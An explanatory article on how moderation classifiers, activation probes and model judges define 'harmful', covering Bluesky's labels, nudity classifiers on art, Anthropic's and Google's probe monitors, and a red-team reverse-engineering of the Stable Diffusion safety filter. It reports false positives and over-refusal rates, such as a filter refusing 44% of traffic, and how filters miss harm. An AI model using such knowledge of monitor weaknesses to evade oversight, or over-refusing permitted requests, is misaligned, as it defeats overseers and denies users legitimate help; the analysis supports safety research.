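# Letting a model's internal categories define what counts as a harmful output

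## What does it mean to let a model's categories define harm?

Online platforms and AI developers use automated systems to find and block harmful material, such as threats, instructions for an attack, or pornography on a site that forbids it. Early image filters estimated how explicit a picture was from the share of its pixels that looked like skin. Current systems mostly use machine learning. People sort many examples into harmful and harmless, and a neural network learns to reproduce the sorting and then sorts material that no person has seen. Some safety systems compare the numbers a network computes while it processes a text or an image with a pattern learned from earlier examples of harm. What gets blocked then depends partly on which cases the network treats as alike. Such a grouping is an internal category, even if no person has ever defined it, and it may differ from the way people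 would group the same cases.

### From a policy word to an action

In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a pink image with a Portuguese title to Instagram to raise awareness of the signs of breast cancer. Five of its eight photographs of symptoms showed uncovered nipples. Instagram removed the post under its rule on adult nudity, although the written rule allowed nudity for educational or medical purposes and specifically mentioned breast cancer awareness. Facebook, Instagram's owner, restored the post after the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, took up the case. The Board found that software alone had detected and removed the post, and that it had failed to recognise the words "breast cancer" on the image.

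Facebook doesn't disclose how its filters work, but Bluesky, a smaller social network, is open enough that an outsider can trace most of what happens to a similar photograph there. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited 10.6 million labels that the network's default moderation service attached to posts in 2025.

The chain starts with a written policy, a rule in ordinary language about what the platform prohibits or wants to label. Bluesky's policy has a "porn" label for explicit sexual images and a separate "nudity" label for images such as artistic nudes. A photograph of a breast examination seems to belong under "nudity", if it needs a label at all.

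Classifiers, however, are trained on labelled examples rather than written definitions. Bluesky buys its image classification from Hive, which has its own definitions. Hive's *Visual Moderation* guide describes a class for realistic nudity that excludes classical paintings, sculptures, and medical or textbook diagrams, but has no exemption for medical photographs. Hive can therefore classify a drawing of a breast examination differently from a photograph of the same examination before Bluesky applies its own policy. To turn its definitions into examples, Hive uses more than 5 million contributors, who have labelled millions of training images.

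When the photograph enters the network, each layer turns it into a new list of numbers, called the layer's activation. The representation of a property, such as bare skin, is the way these numbers encode it. In the simplest case, the property varies along a straight line through the space of possible activations, and researchers call that line a direction. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a whole text or image, and similar items have embeddings that lie close together. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) used CLIP, a model that places pictures and phrases in a shared space of 640 dimensions. They classified a nude by checking whether its embedding was closer to phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" or to phrases such as "Porn".

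In a purpose-built image classifier, the last layers turn activations into a score. In a general-purpose model, developers can add a probe to do this, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations to predict a label such as "harmful". The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activations by a learned weight and adds up the results, which amounts to measuring how far the activations lie along one direction.

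Hive describes the score as the model's certainty that an image meets the company's definition of a class, not as a measure of how much harm the image does. For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists ran a US National Cancer Institute photograph of a clinical breast examination through three commercial classifiers. Google's gave it the highest possible rating for raciness, Microsoft's gave an 82% confidence score that it was explicitly sexual, and Amazon's labeled it "explicit nudity". Amazon's label arguably describes what the photograph shows, but Microsoft's classifier was wrong to treat a medical picture as a sexual one.

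The system treats a case as harmful if its score is above a threshold. Microsoft gives its customers a score between zero and one and lets them interpret it as they prefer. A platform using the same network would have blocked the cancer institute's photograph at a threshold of 0.80 and allowed it at 0.90. Bluesky's published rules require 0.96 for self-harm and 0.90 for sexual activity, so a post that scores 0.89 for sexual activity gets the same treatment as one that scores 0.10.

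The last link is the action. Bluesky by default hides posts with the label "porn" and shows posts with the label "nudity". Its software checks for "porn" first, and a high enough score in Hive's realistic nudity class is sufficient, according to the rules that Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, set out. If the breast examination photograph scored high in that class, it would disappear from most users' feeds as pornography, although nothing in the policy's own description of "porn" fits it. This would happen fast. Half of all "porn" labels arrive within 5.5 seconds of the post. (Bluesky released the rules in 2024 and may have changed them since, but when Singh and colleagues ran them on 336 posts that the service had labelled automatically, they flagged 311.)

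### The meaning of the word and the cases it catches

"Harmful" can refer either to what the people who wrote the policy meant by the word, including its exceptions, or to the set of cases the system flags. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between a term's intension, roughly its meaning, and its extension, the things it applies to. In the Brazilian case, the system flagged a post that the policy's meaning excluded.

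How often this happens depends on the label. In the Bluesky audit, human annotators checked 1,000 labelled posts against the written policy and judged 83.7% of them unsafe. The figure was 100% for "porn" and 80.2% for "graphic media". The automated part of the service also missed some harmful posts. Among 1,000 random posts, the annotators found ten with the kinds of harm it is supposed to catch, and it had caught six, though ten posts are too few for a reliable rate. One cluster of posts labelled "self-harm" shared an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back to protest the erasure of the history of slavery. Scarred skin resembles what that category usually contains, but the posts' message had nothing to do with self-harm.

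The intended meaning is itself imprecise, though. The audit's two main annotators disagreed on 173 of 2,000 posts, even on whether they were safe or unsafe. Nudity is especially hard to classify because the standard definitions depend on purpose. Riccio and colleagues cite a dictionary that defines pornography by what the maker intended the viewer to feel, which the picture often doesn't show. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this difficulty with cases that the policy leaves undecidable until someone supplies the audience or the purpose, such as medical or educational. The best of ten models scored 64.5 out of 100 at recognising which cases were undecidable. A borderline case may therefore be one on which competent judges disagree or one that lies close to a system's threshold, and these are not always the same cases.

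Two systems can share the word "unsafe", agree on nearly every clear example, and still differ on the rest. Riccio and colleagues compared publicly available nudity classifiers. Two of them, NudeNet and OpenNSFW2, flagged 95.8% and 94.7% of about 3,000 pornographic images from Reddit. On about 3,200 nudes from the art site WikiArt, NudeNet flagged 8.0% and OpenNSFW2 flagged 35.8%. A stricter threshold cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenNSFW2 was no stricter on pornography. (A third classifier, Private Detector, flagged only 7.4% of the art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it was probably just more lenient about nudity in general.)

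Labelled examples can be pictured as points, with pornography in one region and holiday snapshots in another. Many different lines separate the two groups perfectly. These lines differ only in how they divide the space between the groups, where oil paintings and medical photographs fall. Which line a network learns depends on its training images, its design and some chance. NudeNet and OpenNSFW2 use the same basic architecture, so the gap between them most likely comes from their training data. The line a system learns between what it counts as harmful and what it does not is called its category boundary.

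Giving both systems the same written policy reduces their disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's full policy to two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. The models usually agreed, but Qwen often applied the label "porn" to adult content that Gemma labelled "sexual". Two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements and preferred Gemma's decision in 89% of them, so in these cases one reading of the policy was better. When the models disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable, the two reviewers agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time.

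### Three ways an internal category enters

The Bluesky filter is separate from what it checks, but developers of large language models can run a detector on the model's own activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. While Google's Gemini model processes a request, the probe reads activations from a middle layer. If its score passes the threshold, the system can step in before the answer continues. The category affects only whether the system steps in, and the model itself is unchanged.

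Developers can also make the category a target of training. They look for the representation of harm inside a model, then change the model so that it erases that representation or steers away from it. This changes what the model can produce, whereas a detector only affects which outputs get through. The method depends on finding the right representation, and Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, question whether developers can assume they have found it. They found that jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, still often succeeded against models altered in this way.

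A developer can also ask a language model directly whether a text is harmful, perhaps giving it a written policy to apply. Even with a policy, the model has to decide what the words cover, and it does so using the similarities it has learned. *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the probability a model gives to opening its reply with a refusal against the probability it gives to opening with an agreement to help. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the harmfulness score, so "harmful" in such a system means, in effect, whatever the model is inclined to refuse. On one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, this did about as well as asking directly, scoring 82.6 against 82.9 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

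In practice, developers combine these methods. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds a short classification instruction after the user's message, then applies a probe to the activations at the end of that instruction. Kramár and colleagues use the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and send the uncertain cases in between, about 8% in one configuration, to a language model with a detection prompt. This combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the margins of error were wide. It also means that the probe's learned category determines which cases are classified by the language model's learned category instead.

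### The cases nobody labelled

All of these methods share a problem. People can label only a finite number of cases, and the model classifies the rest by the similarities it has learned. Hive has millions of labelled images, while Bluesky, which is not among the biggest networks, carried 1.14 billion posts between March and December 2025. For nearly all of those posts, no person decides whether the policy applies. The outcome depends on where the model's boundary falls, and people fixed that boundary only at the cases they labelled.

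Developers accept a model's categories as the definition of harm partly because probes need little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out that a probe reuses activations the model has to compute anyway, so obtaining them takes no extra computation. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language model doing the same job with similar accuracy. *Prompted to Discriminate* reports a larger difference, about a million to one. A company can therefore check every request, where it might otherwise check a sample or nothing.

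The better argument for using a model's categories is that they can cover harms that no rulebook foresees. Trying to list every harm also makes rulebooks very long; Majumdar and colleagues counted 26,298 words in Meta's policy. Hand-written rules can also miss harmful posts that a model's categories pick up. Singh and colleagues looked at 36 unsafe posts that Bluesky's automated service had missed. In 22 of them, a relevant score had fallen short of its threshold. In the other 14, Hive's network had given high scores to classes such as "suggestive", but the posts got through because Bluesky's hand-written rules didn't use those classes.

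A classifier that relies on learned similarity may extend "harmful" to cases nobody would have chosen to include. Gianluca Mauro, one of the Guardian journalists, tried Microsoft's classifier on himself. Bare-chested in long trousers, he scored below 22% for raciness. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, and it was 99% when the bra was held next to him. This is only one man and one classifier, but a policy team would probably never write such a rule. Good performance on familiar material also doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. This is an instance of distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it meets in use.

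People also dispute whose concept of raciness the model uses, since ideas of what is racy differ between cultures and labellers bring those of their own. Another question is who is responsible for a mistake. The user in Brazil received a notice that the post had violated Instagram's guidelines, although no person at the company had made that judgement.

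## How do activations become a verdict of "harmful"?

When a system judges outputs by reading a model's activations, people choose the examples, the reading method and the threshold, even though no person judges each output. These choices are easiest to see in the contrast method, which needs only two averages and a subtraction.

### Subtracting one average from another

A developer runs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts through the model and records the activations at one layer. Averaging the activations of the harmful prompts, number by number, gives one point in activation space, and the harmless prompts give another. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives a direction that runs from typical harmless prompts towards typical harmful ones. The developer then projects each new case on this direction, which means measuring how far along it the case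 lies, and compares the result with a threshold. (An image filter can use the embedding of a word such as "nudity" in place of the averaged examples.)

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, writes the direction w and the score s of a case with activations x as follows:

w = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

s = x · w

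Each μ is an average, and the double bars stand for the length of the difference.

Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the average activation is (4, 1) for harmful examples and (0, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), and dividing it by its length gives the direction (1, 0). A new case at (2.5, 3) scores 2.5 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2.5, so the system flags it if the threshold is 2 but not if it is 3. The second number doesn't affect the score, even though 3 is some way from the average of 1 in both sets and the case may be unlike any example in either.

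The activations don't determine the threshold. A threshold of 2, halfway between the averages, is best only under special conditions, such as when harmful and harmless cases are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Neither condition holds for a public chatbot, where nearly all requests are harmless.

Developers therefore set the threshold by scoring further examples. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) builds its direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then puts the threshold at the 99th percentile of 10,000 harmless ones, so that it flags 1% of them. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) chooses a threshold that about 95% of a set of harmful prompts exceed. This limits misses but not false alarms. On new requests, the threshold for a Llama model blocked 69 of 70 harmless ones, though the test was hard because each harmless request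 had a harmful partner on the same topic. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) lets a monitor flag as many harmless prompts as the model itself refuses.

The threshold matters even when the direction is good. Llorente-Saguer tested directions built from 100 examples per class on 12 small language models. On average, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one 97.5% of the time, but at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the method caught only 70.6% of the harmful prompts. Adjusting the direction to rank the examples better raised these figures to 98.2% and 79.7%.

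The examples and the method of reading also shape the direction. Llorente-Saguer had to strip the final punctuation from every prompt, because the harmful collection used full stops and the harmless one mostly did not, and a full stop alone would have separated them almost perfectly. A model also computes separate activations for each token, the word or piece of a word that it processes at one step. A researcher can use those of the last token or take the highest value of each number across the whole prompt. On the same layer of the same models, these two readings gave directions about 73 degrees apart, which is closer to a right angle than to agreement, though both separated harmful from harmless prompts well. A model therefore doesn't have one "harm direction" that any competent researcher would find. (It is a further question whether any of these directions tracks harm or only its usual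 signs.)

### A probe that learns its weights

Subtracting averages fixes the direction as soon as the developer has chosen the examples and the reading. A supervised probe instead starts with arbitrary weights, and training adjusts them until its predictions fit the labels. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the probe that Anthropic developed to guard its Claude models. At each token t, it estimates the probability that the exchange between user and model is harmful:

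p = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at that token, with those from all the model's layers joined end to end. W holds one learned weight for each number in the list, b is a learned constant, and σ maps any total to a number between 0 and 1. With weights of (1, 0), the case at (2.5, 3) gets a probability of 0.62 if the constant is −2 and 0.38 if it is −3, so changing the constant has the same effect as moving the threshold. Training, unlike the subtraction, could also give the second number some weight if that helped to separate the labelled examples.

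The probe scores every token so that the system can stop an answer partway, but this means a single odd token could trigger it. To prevent this, the researchers average the raw scores, before applying σ, over 16 successive tokens during training. If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, so the one high score does not make the passage look harmful. In use, they replace this with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

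A second adjustment is needed because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring them as harmless. The researchers make the highest-scoring tokens count most in training, so the probe's scores can stay low until the harmful part appears. The same weighting heavily penalises a high score in a harmless exchange, where one flag would cut off the rest of the answer.

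In the full system, the probe scores every exchange and sends those above its threshold, about 5.5% of traffic, to a second classifier. Anthropic made this classifier by further training a small Claude model. The final score combines the two, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. During a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat it and found one serious vulnerability.

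Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. The two rates are probably close, since few people ask about weapons of mass destruction, but the figure doesn't show how many of the refusals were mistakes. A low rate is also partly a design choice. When the researchers compared classifiers, they set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

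"Harmful" here means only content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so we can't infer from the system's flag rate how it would treat fraud or harassment.

### From a written rule to a label

Training fits the probe's readings to labels that come from a written document, which Anthropic calls a constitution. It contains rules in ordinary language about what the system should allow and block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic compares the probe's readings to Claude's "gut intuitions", which is a little misleading because the labels come from written rules.

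*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn the rules into labels. A language model without safety training writes queries for each category in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes refusals, and software adds translated and paraphrased versions of the examples. Each example gets its label from the category it was written for, so no person has to read it. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no labels with scores from a classifier that had already learned from the constitution, so their probe learned that classifier's version of the rules. They report that the original labels worked about as well.

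The constitution that Sharma and colleagues published covers chemical weapons. It takes its list of the most dangerous substances from the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so treaty negotiators supplied part of the definition. It also lists content to treat as harmless. Much of this is ordinary, such as the chemistry of baking, but the list also includes planning a school shooting and creating ransomware, because the classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons. Claude's safety training is supposed to deal with other harms. Including the harmless categories improved the classifiers' detection of attacks by more than 40%.

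A model's existing category of harm may make it harder for the model to learn a written definition. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from several versions of the same Claude model, and the version without any safety training learned the constitution best. They guess that safety training had taught the model to treat all talk of explosives as harmful, while the constitution makes finer distinctions.

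Even a detailed constitution leaves many cases to learned similarity. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which has much harder science questions. No rule forbids difficult exam questions, but they presumably resemble forbidden material more closely than easy ones do. Cunningham and colleagues similarly found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is designed to settle more of these cases in advance. Its constitution pairs each forbidden behaviour with legitimate contexts such as journalism and victim support, and its developers use the pairs to generate harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones.

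The constitution doesn't set the threshold either. The researchers tuned an early version of Anthropic's system to let very little through, and it refused about 44% of traffic to the Claude website. A later version for the same weapons topics wrongly refused about 1.74%, after they improved the training data, expanded the harmless categories and recalibrated the thresholds. For their chemical-weapons classifiers, they looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms below fixed limits, such as 5% on single-question conversations from WildChat.

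### Google's probes for cyber misuse

Google's probes for Gemini, which cover only misuse in cyberattacks, rely more on human labels. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts label the short attack prompts and a set of harmless lookalikes, such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax happened. The domain is difficult because defenders of computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers.

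The simplest Gemini probe scores every token and averages the scores over the whole prompt. It missed 13.69% of short attacks, but 99.13% of attacks in which the harmful request was inside a very long prompt full of computer code. Averaging is probably the reason, since a few high-scoring tokens barely change the mean of hundreds of thousands. The probe that the researchers eventually selected uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, and it missed 8.58% of short attacks and 3.03% of long ones. Taking a maximum can cause false positives, because a long harmless prompt has many chances to produce a high score. One probe that takes a maximum flagged 82.14% of long harmless prompts. The way a probe combines its token scores can therefore greatly change which prompts it classifies as harmful, even when the labels stay the same.

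To set the threshold, Kramár and colleagues put a price on each kind of mistake. The rate of missed attacks gets a weight of 5, the rate of false alarms on harmless security questions gets 2, and the rate of false alarms on ordinary requests gets 50. They then choose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a separate set of examples. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests thus counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. (The weight of 2 affected only the final evaluation, because the examples for setting the threshold included no harmless security questions.)

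These weights reflect a judgement about what users and the public should tolerate, and the researchers later raised the weight on missed attacks from 1 to 5. With a weight of 1, the selected type of probe flagged 0.21% of ordinary requests and missed 16.71% of short attacks. With a weight of 5, it flagged 0.7% and missed 8.58%. The weights also influence which of 100 training runs the researchers keep, but Gemini's activations are the same with either weight.

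Google's system sends only the probe's uncertain cases to a language model, so it needs two thresholds, one at each end of the uncertain range. Anthropic's system sends every exchange above the probe's threshold to the second classifier, so the probe never flags anything alone.

The choice of language model affects how borderline cases are classified. With the same detection prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.09% of the harmless security questions and missed 8.58% of the short attacks, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 6.71% and missed 16.01%. None of eight alternative prompts beat the original on both kinds of error. Rewording the prompt mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other, much as moving a threshold does.

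### Asking a model to judge the text

When a language model judges a text directly, the developer doesn't have to choose a layer or fit a probe's weights. The practice grew out of a training method that Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Constitutional AI*. At the time, developers typically collected tens of thousands of human judgements to teach a model which answers people preferred. Bai and colleagues kept the human judgements about helpfulness but had a model make all the judgements about harm.

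Their method has two stages. First, the model answers a prompt that is likely to draw out something harmful, criticises its own answer in the light of a written principle, and rewrites it. The researchers then train a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the better one according to a principle. Its choices train a scoring model, which rewards good answers during further training. The verdicts therefore shape what the model learns to write, and the method doesn't involve blocking finished outputs. (Developers can also train a model on its internal signals, which raises separate problems.)

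About ten principles replaced the human labels for harm, and the researchers admit they chose them in a "fairly ad hoc" way. One instruction is for the model to identify how its answer is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The instruction doesn't define harm, so the model has to supply a definition from its earlier training. To check that models could do this, the researchers tested them on 438 pairs of answers. Large models that reasoned step by step did nearly as well as scoring models trained on several hundred thousand human judgements. However, the researchers had written and ranked the pairs themselves, so a high score meant agreement with them rather than with the public.

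The documents have since become much longer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes in detail the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have. It has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens, according to *Constitutional adapters* (2026). For that project, researchers gave the full text to Claude Opus 5, which drafted training stories, rewrote them and scored the results. A document this long leaves less for the model to fill in than ten principles did, but the same model interpreted it at every step.

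Many judges get far less guidance. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) gives its judge one paragraph of policy and a scale from 0 to 5, and tells it to spend minimal time thinking. The policy covers terrorist propaganda, malware, and unqualified financial advice for important decisions. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5 and an explicitly open-ended list of harms, which includes dark humour that mishandles a sensitive topic. This judge might rate a tasteless joke about death as harmful, although the first paper's policy doesn't clearly cover it.

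A model's stated verdict can also differ from its behaviour. Yang and colleagues' Prefix Probing, which uses a model's readiness to refuse as a harm score, did slightly better than asking the model directly on three of eight models. On Qwen3-32B, readiness to refuse matched the human labels clearly less well than the model's direct answer did, with an F1 score of 78.6 against 85.9.

### Who supplies each part

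In practice, the methods use one another's results. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) used a judge to rate a model's responses, counted every score of 3 or more as harmful, and subtracted the average activations for the other responses from the average for the harmful ones. The resulting direction reflects the judge's mistakes and the choice of 3 as the cutoff.

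*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Moderation API scores texts for harassment, violence and other kinds of harm but doesn't reveal the threshold it uses to flag them. The paper uses the highest category score as its measure of harm, which treats 0.6 for harassment as equal to 0.6 for violence.

The table shows who or what supplies each part of a verdict.

| Method | Definition of harm | Examples | Features | Threshold |
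|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | The people who compiled the prompt collections, or a judge model | Existing prompt collections, or responses that a judge has rated | The model's activations, at a layer and tokens that the researcher selects | The researcher, often from a target rate of false alarms or misses |
| Anthropic's probe for Claude | Anthropic's constitution, which draws partly on a treaty | Language models that write examples from the constitution | Claude's activations at all layers, with weights from training | Anthropic, with a limit on refusals in mind |
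| Google's probes for Gemini | Google and its cybersecurity experts | Expert-labelled prompts, user traffic and synthetic conversations | Gemini's activations at a middle layer, with weights from training | Google, through the weights it gives to different errors |
| A model as judge | The author of the prompt or constitution, with the judge model filling the gaps | None for the task itself, though the judge's earlier training contained many | The judge model's own, which nobody selects | The judge model if it answers yes or no, the developer if it gives a rating |

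## What happened when an image filter used learned concepts of nudity?

In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Anyone could download it, and its users soon ranged from children to professional artists. Version 1.4 came with a safety filter that replaced explicit pictures with a black image. The filter measured how close each picture was to 17 stored lists of numbers. It contained no written definition of "explicit", and the developers did not say what the lists represented.

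In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) used the public code to work out how the filter operated and which words the numbers represented. The filter is old now, but it is still a useful case because outsiders could examine every part of it, which is seldom possible with commercial filters.

### How CLIP places pictures and words together

The filter relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model that consists of two networks. One turns a picture into an embedding, and the other turns a piece of text into an embedding with the same number of dimensions. According to *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the two networks learn together by predicting which caption belongs to which picture in a batch. Training moves the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart.

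Afterwards, the embedding of the word "nudity" lies relatively close to those of pictures that show it, although nobody has labelled pictures as nude for this purpose. A developer can therefore build a filter for almost any concept by typing a word. However, each word's position depends on the captions people happened to write, so CLIP may place a word close to a certain kind of picture because the two often appear together for some unrelated reason.

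The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings:

cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖)

It is 1 if v and c point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

### The 17 concepts

After Stable Diffusion generated a picture, the filter computed the picture's CLIP embedding, a list of 768 numbers, and measured its cosine similarity to each of the 17 stored vectors. Each vector was the embedding of a word or short phrase and had its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If any similarity exceeded its vector's threshold, the filter blacked out the picture.

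Three further vectors stood for depictions of children. They could not block a picture by themselves. If a picture came close enough to any of them, the filter lowered all 17 thresholds by 0.01. The full rule was to block a picture with embedding v if, for at least one concept i,

cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ − a

where tᵢ is the threshold for that concept and a is 0.01 if the picture matched one of the three child concepts and 0 otherwise. The threshold for "nude" was 0.19, for example. A picture with a similarity of 0.185 to "nude" would normally pass that check, but the filter would block it if it also seemed to show a child.

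An adjustment of 0.01 is larger than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the sexual prompts that produced them, and the average similarity was only between about 0.21 and 0.28. The thresholds were therefore not far below the similarity of a picture to its own description, so a modest accidental association could push a harmless picture above a threshold.

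The developers had to choose the thresholds by judgement. Boykis (2022) points to a setting in the code that shifts all the thresholds at once. According to a comment in the code, a higher value makes the filter stronger but blocks more benign images. The developers left the setting at zero.

### What the hidden words were

The public code contained the thresholds, but the developers had published the words only as embeddings. They told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers ran long lists of words through the same version of CLIP and looked for exact matches. This recovered 15 of the 17 concepts in about a minute, on hardware rentable for less than a dollar. The researchers later learned of a plain list in an obscure public repository, which confirmed their results and supplied the missing phrases.

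All 17 concepts referred to sex or nudity. Some named body parts, and others were general labels such as "nsfw" (not safe for work), "uncensored" and "18+". None concerned violence, and the researchers found that the filter did not stop violent or gory pictures at all. When a picture matched a child concept, the filter only tightened its thresholds for sexual content, so a violent picture of a child could still pass.

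The filter also blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. This was an informal test with one prompt, so 8 in 15 is a rough rate. But only the person in the prompt changed, so CLIP's associations with Trump probably caused the difference. The blocked examples in the paper all exceeded the threshold for "nsfw", and some were also close to "uncensored" and "18+". These words describe how people publish or restrict material rather than what a picture shows, so perhaps they had often appeared in captions near pictures of Trump, though nobody has established this. The filter made similar mistakes with abstract images, some of which matched both "nude" and one of the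 child concepts.

### Two faults, and what documentation would have revealed

The filter didn't block violent images because its developers left violence out of their chosen concepts. CLIP can represent violence, so they could have added a vector for it, as they did for "nude". Publishing the 17 words would have revealed the omission. Companies that built products on Stable Diffusion could then have added their own violence filter instead of assuming that a "safety filter" covered it.

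The blocked swimsuit pictures had a different cause, the associations CLIP had learned. A published list would not have revealed this problem, because "nsfw" looks like a sensible entry. Someone had to test the filter on pictures to find it. Rando and colleagues therefore recommend that developers publish both a filter's design and a regularly updated record of its known failures. Users could have learned about the swimsuit pictures from such a record, but only after someone had found the mistake.

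The two faults are partly linked. A developer who knew that "nsfw" matched pictures of a politician could drop the word and rely on more concrete ones. This might have fixed many of the swimsuit cases without changing CLIP, although the researchers did not try it. Keeping the words secret made such repairs harder for outsiders, and Rando and colleagues reasonably concluded that this harm outweighed the benefit of sparing users some explicit words.

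In a comparison compiled in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the filter scored 78.5 out of 100 on sexual images, the one category it covered, while NudeNet scored 62.4. It has no score in the other eight categories, which include violence and self-harm. Whether its mistakes mattered also depended on how the filter was used. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) declined to use it for measuring inappropriate content because it had so many false positives, but considered it suitable for warning users.

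### Nudity classifiers and art

The Stable Diffusion filter contained no concept of acceptable nudity, so it could treat a painted nude differently from pornography only if the painting happened to lie further from the 17 vectors. Classifiers trained on labelled pictures could in principle do better, because their training data can include nudes labelled as safe.

Riccio and colleagues tested this with the three public classifiers, NudeNet, OpenNSFW2 and Private Detector. Besides the WikiArt nudes and the pornography, they obtained 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had removed between 2016 and 2023. The works were by almost 80 artists and came through Don't Delete Art, a group that campaigns against such removals. NudeNet flagged 34.7% of them, OpenNSFW2 47.9% and Private Detector 21.5%, each well above the same classifier's rate on WikiArt.

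The classifiers rarely agreed on which works to flag. All three flagged only 5 of the 143, and all three passed 55. For the other 83, more than half of the collection, the outcome depended on which classifier a platform used. The works that all three flagged tended to show the body in the centre of the picture, with fewer other objects or artistic elements around it, but they were no more explicit than the works that all three passed.

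The mistakes also varied by subject and artist. NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the female nudes on WikiArt and 5.5% of the male ones, and Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. OpenNSFW2 flagged both at about the same rate, so the bias isn't inevitable. All three classifiers flagged 11 of the 53 paintings by Zinaida Serebriakova, but 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. This may be because Modigliani's figures are more stylised, though the study did not test this.

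Riccio and colleagues then trained the three classifiers further on WikiArt nudes and pornography. All three became more than 95% accurate on new pictures from these two sources, but their pass rates on the censored works converged to only around 60%. Private Detector's pass rate on these works fell from 78.5% to 57.9%.

The researchers conclude that visual information may not be enough to separate art from pornography, but distribution shift seems at least as likely an explanation. About two thirds of the censored works are photographs or photorealistic drawings, while WikiArt consists largely of older art. A classifier could score well on both training sources by learning to tell paintings from photographs, but it would then do worse on photographic art.

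Their own CLIP method, which compares a picture with phrases for pornography and for artistic nudity, also counts against the conclusion. With five phrases of each kind, it passed 84.7% of the censored works and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes. CLIP received only the picture, without a title or artist's statement, so the picture must have contained much of the necessary information. However, the method caught only 82.8% of the pornography, less than NudeNet or OpenNSFW2. The pictures it missed were mostly of women in refined poses and lighting.

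The Stable Diffusion filter also used CLIP, but it checked only whether a picture was close to a forbidden concept. If a filter also compares the picture with phrases for art, it can test whether the picture is closer to pornography than to art, so a painted nude can be close to "nude" and still pass.

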